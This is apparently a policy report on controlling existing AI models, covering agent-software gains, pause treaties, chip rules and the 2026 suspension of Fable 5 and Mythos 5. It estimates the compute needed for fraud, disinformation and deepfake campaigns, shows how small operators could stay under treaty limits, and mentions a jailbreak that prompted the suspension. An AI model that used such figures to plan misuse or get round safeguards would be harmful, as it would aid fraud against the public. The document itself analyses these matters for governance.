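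The software around a model made a large difference for older models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, collected published results on coding tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved between 23 and 39 per cent of them, depending on the software. Better software raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 20 points, from 34 to 54 per cent, while replacing it with the later Opus 4 inside one program raised the score by 24 points, from 49 to 73 per cent. For Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, scores varied by only about four points across different software.

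DeepSeek ran the most direct test of successive versions of the same software. It ran V4.1-Flash in four releases of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and measured how many problems the model solved on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. From the oldest release to the newest, the scores were 68.4, 68.7, 69.8 and 68.6 per cent. They show no steady improvement, though the model had trained with several versions of Claude Code, which may have reduced the differences. Scores varied more between products, from 65.5 to 74.2 per cent across eight setups. The highest came from one of the simplest programs, which gave the model a single command-line tool.

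Other researchers have found bigger effects with recent models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a 9.5-point range for Opus 4.5 and cites independent monitoring that found 11 to 15 points on *SWE-bench Verified*. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison of three programs and five models in which changing the program moved one model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a test of general assistant work. In most such comparisons, different teams built the programs with different budgets, so the results cannot show which features helped. More features do not always help, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists one case in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80 to 100 per cent.

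Existing models can also make other models more capable. In *HarnessX* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly rewrote the software around other models, whose weights stayed the same. Success rates rose in 14 of 15 combinations of model and test, by 14.5 per cent on average. On one test the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B gained 44 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11 per cent. Some rounds lowered success rates, and one combination lost 14 per cent in a single round before recovering. A ban on new training would not stop this kind of work, because the model doing the rewriting already exists.

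### Whether the gains run out

Several of these results support the view that gains from enhancements level off and large gains still require new models. Software made much less difference to Opus 4 than to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and successive versions of Claude Code made almost no difference to V4.1-Flash. *HarnessX* found that weaker models gained most, because they made more of the mistakes that general changes to the software can fix. Once a model did well, the remaining failures needed fixes specific to each task.

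*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) compared the effects of newer models, better prompts and a different harness in one experiment, in which agents had to reuse published neuroscience data. Replacing Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 significantly improved the results, as did better prompts. A different harness had no significant effect on Opus's results and made GPT's results worse.

The tests may cause part of this saturation. A model that already solves three-quarters of a benchmark has little room to improve on it, and V4.1-Flash's reasoning gains were largest on the problems that were hardest for it. The 9.5-point range for Opus 4.5 also shows that strong models still benefit from the right software.

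A deeper problem with comparing old and new models is that a new model's advantage combines the effects of a new main training run and new post-training. The experiments separate the effects of a model from those of its software fairly well, but they do not separate the effects of these two stages of training. DeepSeek's results suggest that the effect of post-training can be large, since V4.1-Flash scored far higher than V4-Pro on agent tasks from a similar starting point.

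Progress after a halt would therefore depend on which kinds of development stop. If developers could still do large-scale post-training on existing models, progress on agent tasks would probably continue for some time. If they could change only the software, tools and reasoning time, they would probably still make gains, but mostly with weaker models and on tasks that people had not yet tried to automate. There is no good evidence that such changes alone could sustain the recent pace of improvement.

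### What release-day tests and compute thresholds miss

Developers usually assess a model's dangers before release, using the agent software available at the time. If an evaluator had set the threshold for concern at half of the coding tasks in the survey above, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been below it with the software that gave it 34 per cent and above it with the software that gave it 54 per cent. The developer of a hosted model can repeat the assessment and change the safeguards, but by the time an open-weight model is reassessed, people have already downloaded the weights.

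A single score can also understate what a model can already do. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) ran Opus 4.5 with two different programs on 39 tasks from CORE-Bench, which asks models to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The model solved 32 tasks with each program, but the results differed on 12 tasks, so it solved 38 of the 39 with at least one program. Some of the difference may be luck, since the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, but an attacker can also try more than once.

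Evaluators can narrow the gap by trying harder. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing each model with several programs, because on some benchmarks changing the program substantially changed which models seemed best. The British testers of GLM-5.2 made no special effort of this kind, so later work could surpass their results. To allow for improvements nobody has yet invented, Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a lower level of ability than the one evaluators consider dangerous. The right width is hard to choose, because the 20-point range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the four-point range for Opus 4 and 4.5 imply very different buffers.

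Training-compute thresholds miss most of the capability a model gains after training. Under the European guidelines, anyone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties when the modification uses a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning that uses 1 per cent is more than 30 times below that level. California counts fine-tuning towards its threshold, but better software, new tools and longer reasoning add little or nothing to the total. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations is below the European threshold of 10^25, but an enhancement equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute would make it perform on the relevant task like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Treaty writers disagree about whether a threshold should count compute used in post-training and inference, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

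Kembery calls models improved in this way "augmented". Augmentation is the A in SHADOW, his acronym for the five routes by which he expects AI to outgrow the "Big Compute" picture. In his account, it depends on "capability keys", such as prompts and fine-tuned weights, which unlock new abilities and can be shared online like any other file. He suggests picturing a high-water mark instead of a frontier, because people can still use and improve the older models below the mark.

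The evidence for the five routes is uneven. Measurements since 2023 support the augmented route, at least for weaker models. In 2024, Kembery judged that decentralised computing did not yet matter much. One marketplace for spare capacity offered 85 Nvidia A100 chips, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. He presents the routes as overlapping hypotheses and allows that small models may stop improving at some unknown ceiling.

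### What pause proposals would leave running

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and they ask the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

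The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. It names no activity that should end and does not mention post-training or existing models. A future agreement on automated research might well cover post-training, since that is part of what AI researchers do. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. That vagueness probably helped attract signatures from people who disagree about whether a slowdown is needed.

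*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, contains a much more specific proposal, a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need inspectors' approval and could use only approved techniques. Smaller runs would need no permission. The treaty would also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence.

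Under the draft, data centres could keep serving existing models to customers while inspectors checked that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already been trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Because the weights of many are public, they conclude that governments cannot stop people from using these models but can stop people from modifying them heavily. The draft therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and bans it above 10^23 operations.

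That limit would allow much of the work described above. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, fine-tuning at 1 per cent of the original compute would take exactly 10^23 operations. Fine-tuning at Toolformer's 0.1 per cent would take 10^22, which would not need approval. The fine-tuning that removed Llama 2's safety training used about 250 times less than that. Large-scale post-training of the kind DeepSeek described would probably fall under the ban, depending on how much compute it uses.

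The limits would be harder to enforce against small operators. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 such chips could perform 10^22 operations in about a week. At that speed, a small group could secretly pass the post-training limit of 10^23 operations after about ten weeks, though reaching the 10^24 limit would take about two years.

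The treaty's limits would probably not cover prompts and agent software. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as prompting. Scher and colleagues recognize this weakness and warn that an innovation that got much more out of inference or fine-tuning would be a major risk to the agreement. They want governments to act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by being run, because after that governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures.

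## Controls on the chips that run existing models

To produce output, a trained model needs a chip to load its weights and carry out billions of operations for every word. Governments can therefore try to limit a model already in use by limiting the hardware that runs it, though how well this works depends on the scale of use.

### What it takes to run a model

Memory sets the minimum. To answer at a useful speed, a machine has to hold the model's weights in fast memory. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, but users can round the weights to 4 bits with a modest loss of quality, which engineers call quantization. Each weight then takes half a byte:

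- 30 billion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 15 GB
- 1 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB

The machine also needs memory for the conversation, and more as conversations grow longer or more numerous. A gaming card with 24 GB can hold the 15 GB model and a long conversation. The 500 GB model needs something like a server with eight H100 chips, which have 80 GB each. Apple has sold a desktop computer with 512 GB, which would barely hold that model. GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in November 2026, has 750 billion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. At 4 bits, it would take 375 GB.

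Memory also limits speed, because the chip has to reread the weights it uses for every token. A gaming card that reads 1,000 GB a second can read 15 GB of weights about 65 times a second, so it produces at most about 65 tokens a second in a single conversation, which is much faster than anyone reads. Many of the largest models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, a design called mixture of experts. If a trillion-parameter model used 32 billion parameters per token, the computer would have to read 16 GB each time, and a desktop that reads 800 GB a second could produce up to 50 tokens a second. A hobbyist with several thousand dollars can therefore run a very large model for one person, though real speeds are lower than these limits.

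The total cost of serving a model grows with the number of users. A busy server still costs far less per user than a home computer, because a chip can process dozens of conversations each time it reads the model's weights. Suppose a server with eight H100s produces 5,000 tokens a second across all its conversations, and each user takes 20,000 tokens a day. The server produces 432 million tokens a day, enough for about 21,600 people if demand were constant. Two million users would need at least 93 such servers, or about 740 chips.

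Providers do run short of computing power for models they have already trained. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for Kimi K3 because demand had outrun its computing power (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*).

### When reasoning moves computing from training to use

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this dependence on hardware may grow. Letting a model reason for longer moves part of the computing needed for better answers from a single training run to every later use. If most of the extra computing goes into use, Ord reasoned, open or stolen weights matter less, because whoever holds them must still pay for the computing that makes the model capable. The first models to match human experts would also have less immediate effect, because running many copies would be expensive.

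At higher effort, the average answer from DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash to very hard mathematics problems roughly tripled in length. The server in the example above could give about 14,900 of the shorter answers a day but only 5,000 of the longer ones, so anyone who wants to use such reasoning on a large scale needs about three times the hardware for the same number of answers.

The argument is weaker for a harm that needs only a few good answers. At 65 tokens a second, a gaming card generates one of those longer answers in 22 minutes, so its owner can wait. The extra cost also tends to fall. Ord acknowledged that developers might use the heavy reasoning internally to train the next model, which could then reach similar answers with less computation. Prices for older levels of ability have already fallen steeply. OpenAI charged $120 per million output tokens for a version of GPT-4 in early 2023,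 and about a fifteenth of that for GPT-4.1, which did about as well or better on many tests. Heavier reasoning therefore affects how often people can use the newest abilities, and how long those abilities stay expensive, more than whether anyone can use them.

### How much computing a fraud or disinformation campaign needs

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) of the research organisation RAND tried to measure the hardware that harmful campaigns need. He studied models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which by the arithmetic above need no more than about 15 GB of memory at 4 bits.

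Puri first asked how quickly small models gain the abilities of larger ones. He collected the scores of more than 5,000 open-weight language models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Each score was an average over six tests, including mathematics, graduate-level science and following instructions. For each date, he took all the models that beat a given score and recorded the size that a quarter of them fell below. The size needed to score 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year. Size also fell for the other scores he plotted, between 30 and 50 per cent, and when he used each test separately. A tenfold fall would take a model from 150 GB, which needs a server or an expensive workstation, to 15 GB.

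The best open-weight model on the leaderboard scored 52 per cent, well above 35 per cent. Puri acknowledges that many developers tune models to such tests, which makes small models look more useful than they are. He dated each model by when its developer first uploaded a settings file, so a model improved later under the same name would look older than it was. Judging by when he consulted his sources, the data probably end around May 2025, so they cannot show whether the pace continued into 2026.

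He then simulated four kinds of campaign. To avoid choosing their size arbitrarily, he based each on a real case:

| Campaign | Real case behind it | Simulated work |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Impostors cost Ubiquiti, a maker of network equipment, more than $46 million in 2015 | 2,500 to 25,000 emails over 15 to 30 days |
| Disinformation | 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 tweets about Brexit in two weeks | 50,000 to 100,000 posts over 15 to 30 days |
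| Fake nude images | People downloaded the DeepNude program more than 95,000 times in its first week in 2019 | 75,000 to 150,000 images over 50 to 100 days |
| Voice cloning | A quarter of American adults in one survey had met such a scam or knew somebody who had | One spoken exchange, with a reply in a cloned voice within one or two seconds |

Puri ran small text, image and speech models on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2017, and recorded how many operations and how much memory traffic each task took. He added up the tasks in each campaign and repeated the sum many times with different message lengths, image sizes and model sizes. He raised the upper estimates tenfold to cover work he had left out, such as researching victims, and lowered the lower estimates tenfold because people keep finding more efficient ways to run models.

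Most of the resulting estimates were within the capacity of a single V100 or a single M2 Ultra, an Apple desktop chip. A cluster of ten V100s exceeded the highest estimate for every campaign. Puri found that such a cluster would cost thousands of dollars second-hand. American export rules did not restrict either chip. The memory arithmetic above gives a similar result for the disinformation campaign. At 65 tokens a second, a gaming card would take about 21 hours to write 65,000 posts of 75 tokens each, even one post at a time.

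The simulation covers only producing text, images and sound. An organiser also needs accounts, telephone numbers, victims' details and a way to move money, and the phishing case assumes the attacker already has access to the company's email. Matching the number of tweets in the Brexit campaign also gives little evidence of whether anyone believed them.

Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size can run these campaigns successfully. He cites experiments in which models with 7 billion parameters were politically persuasive, and others in which people recognised fake faces or voices only about 60 per cent of the time. But his phishing evidence comes from Claude 3.5, a hosted model whose emails were as persuasive as those of human experts. Because small models place higher in a public ranking of chatbots, he infers that they can now do the same. This inference is plausible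 for short, fluent emails but less certain for a long conversation with a suspicious victim.

### Why governments cannot simply lower the threshold

A government could respond by controlling much smaller amounts of computing. Puri tested this by estimating how much computing ordinary users need. Predicting the shapes of 559 proteins with AlphaFold took between 10^17 and 10^18 operations, and training a system that recommends advertisements took ten times more. He also looked at four hours of object recognition in a self-driving car, a day of transcription in a 20-person call centre, and a day of screening a 1,000-person company's emails for phishing. He concluded that each of these took more computing than any of the harmful campaigns.

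That seems too strong for the smallest jobs. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the smallest version of the disinformation campaign, 50,000 posts of 50 tokens from a model with 2 billion parameters, takes about 10^16 operations. Puri's estimates for the call centre and the email screening are lower, at most 10^14 and 10^15. The larger jobs support his conclusion better. The largest version of the campaign, 100,000 posts of 100 tokens from a model with 30 billion parameters, takes about 6 × 10^17 operations, which is within the range for the protein study. A limit strict enough to stop the campaign would also stop the protein study, and officials counting operations could not tell the two apart.

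Defenders of compute controls reply that a limit on computing power can at least stop harmful campaigns from growing. Puri accepts this for drone swarms and mass surveillance, where more of it allows more damage. He doubts that it holds for disinformation or pathogen design, because a small operation can already do great harm.

Home hardware also keeps getting more useful. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that one top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run open models as good as the world's best from six to 12 months earlier. It warned that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical work may be longer. Open-weight models of any size trailed the frontier by roughly four to seven months on the 2026 measurements, so being limited to one home computer seems to add months rather than years. But Epoch AI made its estimate before the leading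 Chinese developers moved to much larger models. Z.ai designed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times. These would take about 1,500 GB even at 4 bits each. If the best open models keep growing, home users will depend more on smaller models trained to imitate them.

### The American rule on rented computing

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies unable to buy the most advanced chips could apparently rent time on them elsewhere, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. BIS closed most of this route with an interim final rule effective 19 November. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if they know that it gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total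 processing performance (TPP). These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or 19 other countries under American arms embargoes.

TPP is a chip's peak number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit. With the newer B300, 223 chips are enough. By the same formula, a V100 has a TPP of about 2,000, since it performs up to 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and Puri's ten-chip cluster has about 20,000. The trigger is 600 times higher:

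| Hardware | What it can do | TPP | Compared with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten V100s | Run any of Puri's four campaigns | 20,000 | 1/600 |
| Eight H100s | Run a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits | 127,000 | 1/95 |
| 758 H100s | Serve about 2 million people, on the assumptions above | 12 million | The trigger |
| 100,000 H100s | Train a model with 10^26 operations in 39 days | 1.6 billion | 130 times higher |

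A company that stays just below the trigger, with 758 H100s running at 30 per cent of their peak speed, could still complete a training run of 10^24 operations in about 51 days. On the same chips, the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 would take roughly five months, and a run of 10^25 operations would take some 17 months.

A data centre cannot avoid the limit by dividing work among several sites. BIS adds up the computing a customer uses across data centres that share resources and workloads through physical or digital connections. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the count as including all access by companies from the listed countries, so two customers using 400 H100s each could together exceed the limit.

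The rule also applies to use through intermediaries. According to Holland & Knight, BIS counts access by a customer from another country if that customer trains models for a company from a listed country or provides models to one. Access therefore counts whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. The main exception covers systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as an online shop's recommendations, and do not generate anything new. Suppliers of these systems have to report the arrangement.

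To enforce this, BIS requires chip sellers to check who will use the chips by obtaining the data centre's records of who its customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

The rule also applies to chips already installed. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a new transfer within the country, which requires a licence. Sellers have to warn buyers of this at the time of sale (National Law Review, 2026). Data centres that already provided a large amount of computing to companies from the listed countries had 90 days to obtain a licence, and in guidance issued on 1 December BIS set the deadline at 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*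 (2026). BIS will decide each application on its merits. The penalty for operators that continue without a licence is to "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

That penalty matters mainly to operators that want to buy more chips. BIS cannot switch off a chip in Johor or São Paulo the way Anthropic switched off its own models in June. The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips were never exported.

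### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS presents the rule as a way to align rented computing with existing controls on shipments, and claims that those controls already covered much of this renting. A rule from October 2023 restricted chips sent abroad "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says that this always included chips in a third country if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of their computing. It advises companies that broke the older rule under this reading to report themselves.

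Lawyers have objected to both the claim about the past and the new power. WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it doubted it already had that authority. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about earlier data centres "significant but contestable".

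BIS partly answers this objection by writing the rule to regulate the export and transfer of chips, which existing law covers, and treating the renting as a forbidden use of them. That argument is strongest for new sales to a data centre with Chinese customers, and weakest for a foreign operator that bought its chips lawfully years ago and has only changed its customers. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licences for existing services would lift. Until a court or Congress settles the matter, cautious companies will probably follow the rule anyway, because they need to keep buying American chips.

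### The first effects

Most early reports are about training new models. The Business Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that GLM-5.5 had missed its planned November release, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and that the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which rents most of its training computers and prefers overseas providers, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027.

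Financing has become harder too. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that bankers were reassessing loans to Aolani Cloud, a Singaporean company that planned to buy Nvidia chips to provide computing to ByteDance. Aolani said it was working to comply. Chinese companies were also looking for data centres in Europe and the United States that they could use through local firms with no obvious ties to China.

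In The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Jia Zijian, founder of the education company Inspired AI, calls the effect on firms that build applications minimal, because very few of them train their own models and those that do don't need very powerful chips. This is one executive's view, given shortly after the rule appeared, but it is consistent with how little computing power these firms need. A firm that adds a finished model to its product can use a provider's servers or run a small model itself, and neither requires the firm to have 758 H100s of its own.

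The effect on running models could grow if the providers themselves ran short, as Moonshot did in July, before the rule existed. However, Chinese chips can replace American ones more easily for running models than for training them. Some Chinese companies already used Huawei's chips to run models while still preferring Nvidia's for training. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei chips as well. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that China's chip industry still struggled to supply enough computing for training, and that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

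The reports cover only the first few weeks, and several of the sources work for companies with an interest in the outcome. They also provide no way to separate the rule's effects from those of the campaign against distillation, which began earlier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation affect updates to existing models sooner, whereas limits on computing affect the large training runs for new ones.

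### Chips already sold, smuggled chips and location checks

A control on new sales does not remove existing chips. The V100s in Puri's study were about nine years old in 2026, and chips of that age can still run models that write emails and clone voices. American policy has also added to the stock of chips inside China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that licences for certain advanced chips bound for China would be refused with case-by-case review.

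Companies in China have built several large clusters with smuggled Nvidia chips, but industry insiders told the Hindustan Times that these were far from enough to meet the demand for training. Running a model takes far fewer chips. On the assumptions used earlier, one smuggled server of eight H100s is enough for about 20,000 ordinary users, or for any of Puri's campaigns several times over.

Some American senators want the Commerce Department to track AI chips so that it can detect diversion. One method is for a trusted computer at a known place to send a coded message to the chip and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 200 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up past this limit, so the owner of a chip in Shenzhen cannot make it appear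 to be near Singapore.

A location check could expose chips that have left the country where their buyer declared them. It would not help with a chip that stays in a Malaysian data centre while a customer in Beijing rents it, because the chip is still where it was declared to be. It also would not identify the model running on the chip or the purpose of the work. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, also rents computing in Malaysia to Chinese companies. Location checks could address the suspected diversion, but addressing the rentals would require checks on customers. Neither kind of check applies to gaming cards that people use at home.

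### The scale of use that chip controls can limit

Chip controls can reach operations that need hundreds of advanced chips for a long time, such as hosting a service for millions of users, surveilling a large population or training a new model. Even then, the remote-access rule applies only if the customer has ties to a listed country, and the operator needs a reason to care about future supplies of American chips. A company from an unlisted country would face no limit on the size of the same operation.

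A wide range of hardware is more powerful than a gaming card but falls below the rule's threshold, and most people cannot own it. An operator who needs such hardware usually has to rent it, and the rental company may notice something wrong. That company's own checks, and any legal duty to make them, then matter more than export licences do.

Suppose the fraud ring from the first section used a model to make live telephone calls. The model would have to produce perhaps 15 tokens a second for each call, so the eight-chip server described above could handle about 330 calls at once. A million simultaneous calls would need about 3,000 such servers, or 24,000 H100s, which is more than 30 times the trigger. If the ring had ties to a listed country, a licensing rule could stop it from renting that many. But a thousand simultaneous calls would need only three or four servers. With one of the small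 models that Puri studied, the ring would need even less hardware and could buy it second-hand.

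## Withdrawing a hosted model compared with recalling released weights

When a provider withdraws a hosted model, even a fraud ring small enough to stay under every limit on chips loses access that day. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which showed how quickly a hosted model can become unavailable. Nobody can withdraw a model in a comparable way once its weights are on other people's computers.

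### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the first model in the company's powerful Mythos class for general use, with safeguards to keep ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Mythos 5, which went to a much smaller group, was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

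The order reached Anthropic on Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it applied even to the company's foreign employees. Anthropic shut down both models for everyone and kept its other models online.

A warning from Amazon seems to have prompted the order. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the host Jordan Schneider recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the administration the day before about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had uncovered a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026)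 mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a second letter, which let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first.

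On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), which quotes the letter. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick also confirmed the change publicly. Users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They had used it for three days before losing access for more than 18 days.

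Before restoring access, Anthropic trained a better classifier, a program that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, according to The Free Press Journal. Anthropic also said that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's testers did not share the alarm behind the order, but only Anthropic has made this finding public.

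### What users lost, and what they could use instead

Anthropic could end all use at once because the models ran on its own servers, but it could not single out foreign users. A provider that checked every user's nationality could have complied by blocking only foreign users, but it would have had to collect identity documents on a huge scale.

The disruption was worst for companies that had built the model into their own software. Greenberg Traurig warned that sales platforms and coding tools might call Fable 5 without any employee choosing it, and that companies with only American staff would lose service too. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June.

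Customers could still switch to Opus 4.8, which had been available before Fable 5, though Greenberg Traurig advised them to check first whether contracts, data rules or internal testing requirements allowed the change. Better models were hard to get. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. The open-weight GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June, but CAISI measured it as about six months behind the frontier. Most users therefore went back to roughly what they had been using a week earlier. Losing a model they had built on for a year would have disrupted their work much more.

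The political damage may last longer. *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, in the National Law Review, reports that at the G7 summit that month President Macron of France warned that an American power to "turn off the switch" would harm both the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it. The article adds that Chinese open-weight models are cheaper and that the United States cannot switch them off, although companies that use them face legal risks of their own.

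The order's effect on harm depends on which capabilities it made unavailable. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities, an attacker needed only to change providers. Hoefer describes two approaches a government might take. Under an incremental-risk approach, it controls a model only if the model adds materially to what an adversary can already do. Under a capability-based approach, it controls any model with a sensitive capability, whatever else is on the market. In defence of the second approach, he argues that nobody can "un-export" a capability after it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

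That defence is stronger for open weights than for a hosted model. An official who waits a week before acting on a hosted model can still switch it off for everyone. The delay is harmful mainly if users obtain something in that week that they can keep, such as working attack code or enough answers to distil the model.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Commerce relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A section of the export regulations lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Both provisions apply only to exports. Under American rules, the relevant kinds of export are sending an item abroad and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside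 the United States. The second is called a deemed export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a conversation with a model is an export or a release of technology. The user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights, design or source code. BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Its earlier advice on cloud services supports the same view, and also complicates the November chip rule. Mayer Brown cites three such opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that were still on the BIS website. The provision on military intelligence also names particular countries, whereas the order applied to all foreigners, including Canadians.

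The government also has arguments. Hoefer notes that export controls have long covered intangible things such as software and technical data. Distillation makes remote access look more like a transfer, because someone who collects enough of a model's answers can reproduce part of its ability. Anthropic itself has warned about this. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual output could count as controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. This would settle whether anything was released, because the user plainly receives the output. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services.

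*Harvard Law Review* answers the distillation argument with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code, slowly, from the object code that a computer runs, but the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It would be odd to treat the mere possibility of distillation more strictly. Rozenshtein's theory fits the regulations better, but Commerce named the models in its letter and did not mention any particular output.

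Sanctions law might not have solved the problem. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute behind them bars controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers may count as such. On these arguments, an order against all foreign users looks hard to defend, and one aimed at particular countries or outputs would stand a better chance. Commerce withdrew its order a week after Legion sued, which left the suit with no order to challenge. The November rule on rented chips avoids part of this difficulty by regulating the hardware.

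Since July, providers have again decided for themselves whom to serve. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites reporting that OpenAI and Google supplied Singaporean subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three companies on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military. This was legal. OpenAI has suspended users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. A provider can close an account as soon as it knows who controls it, but finding that out is much harder.

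### The European power to withdraw a model

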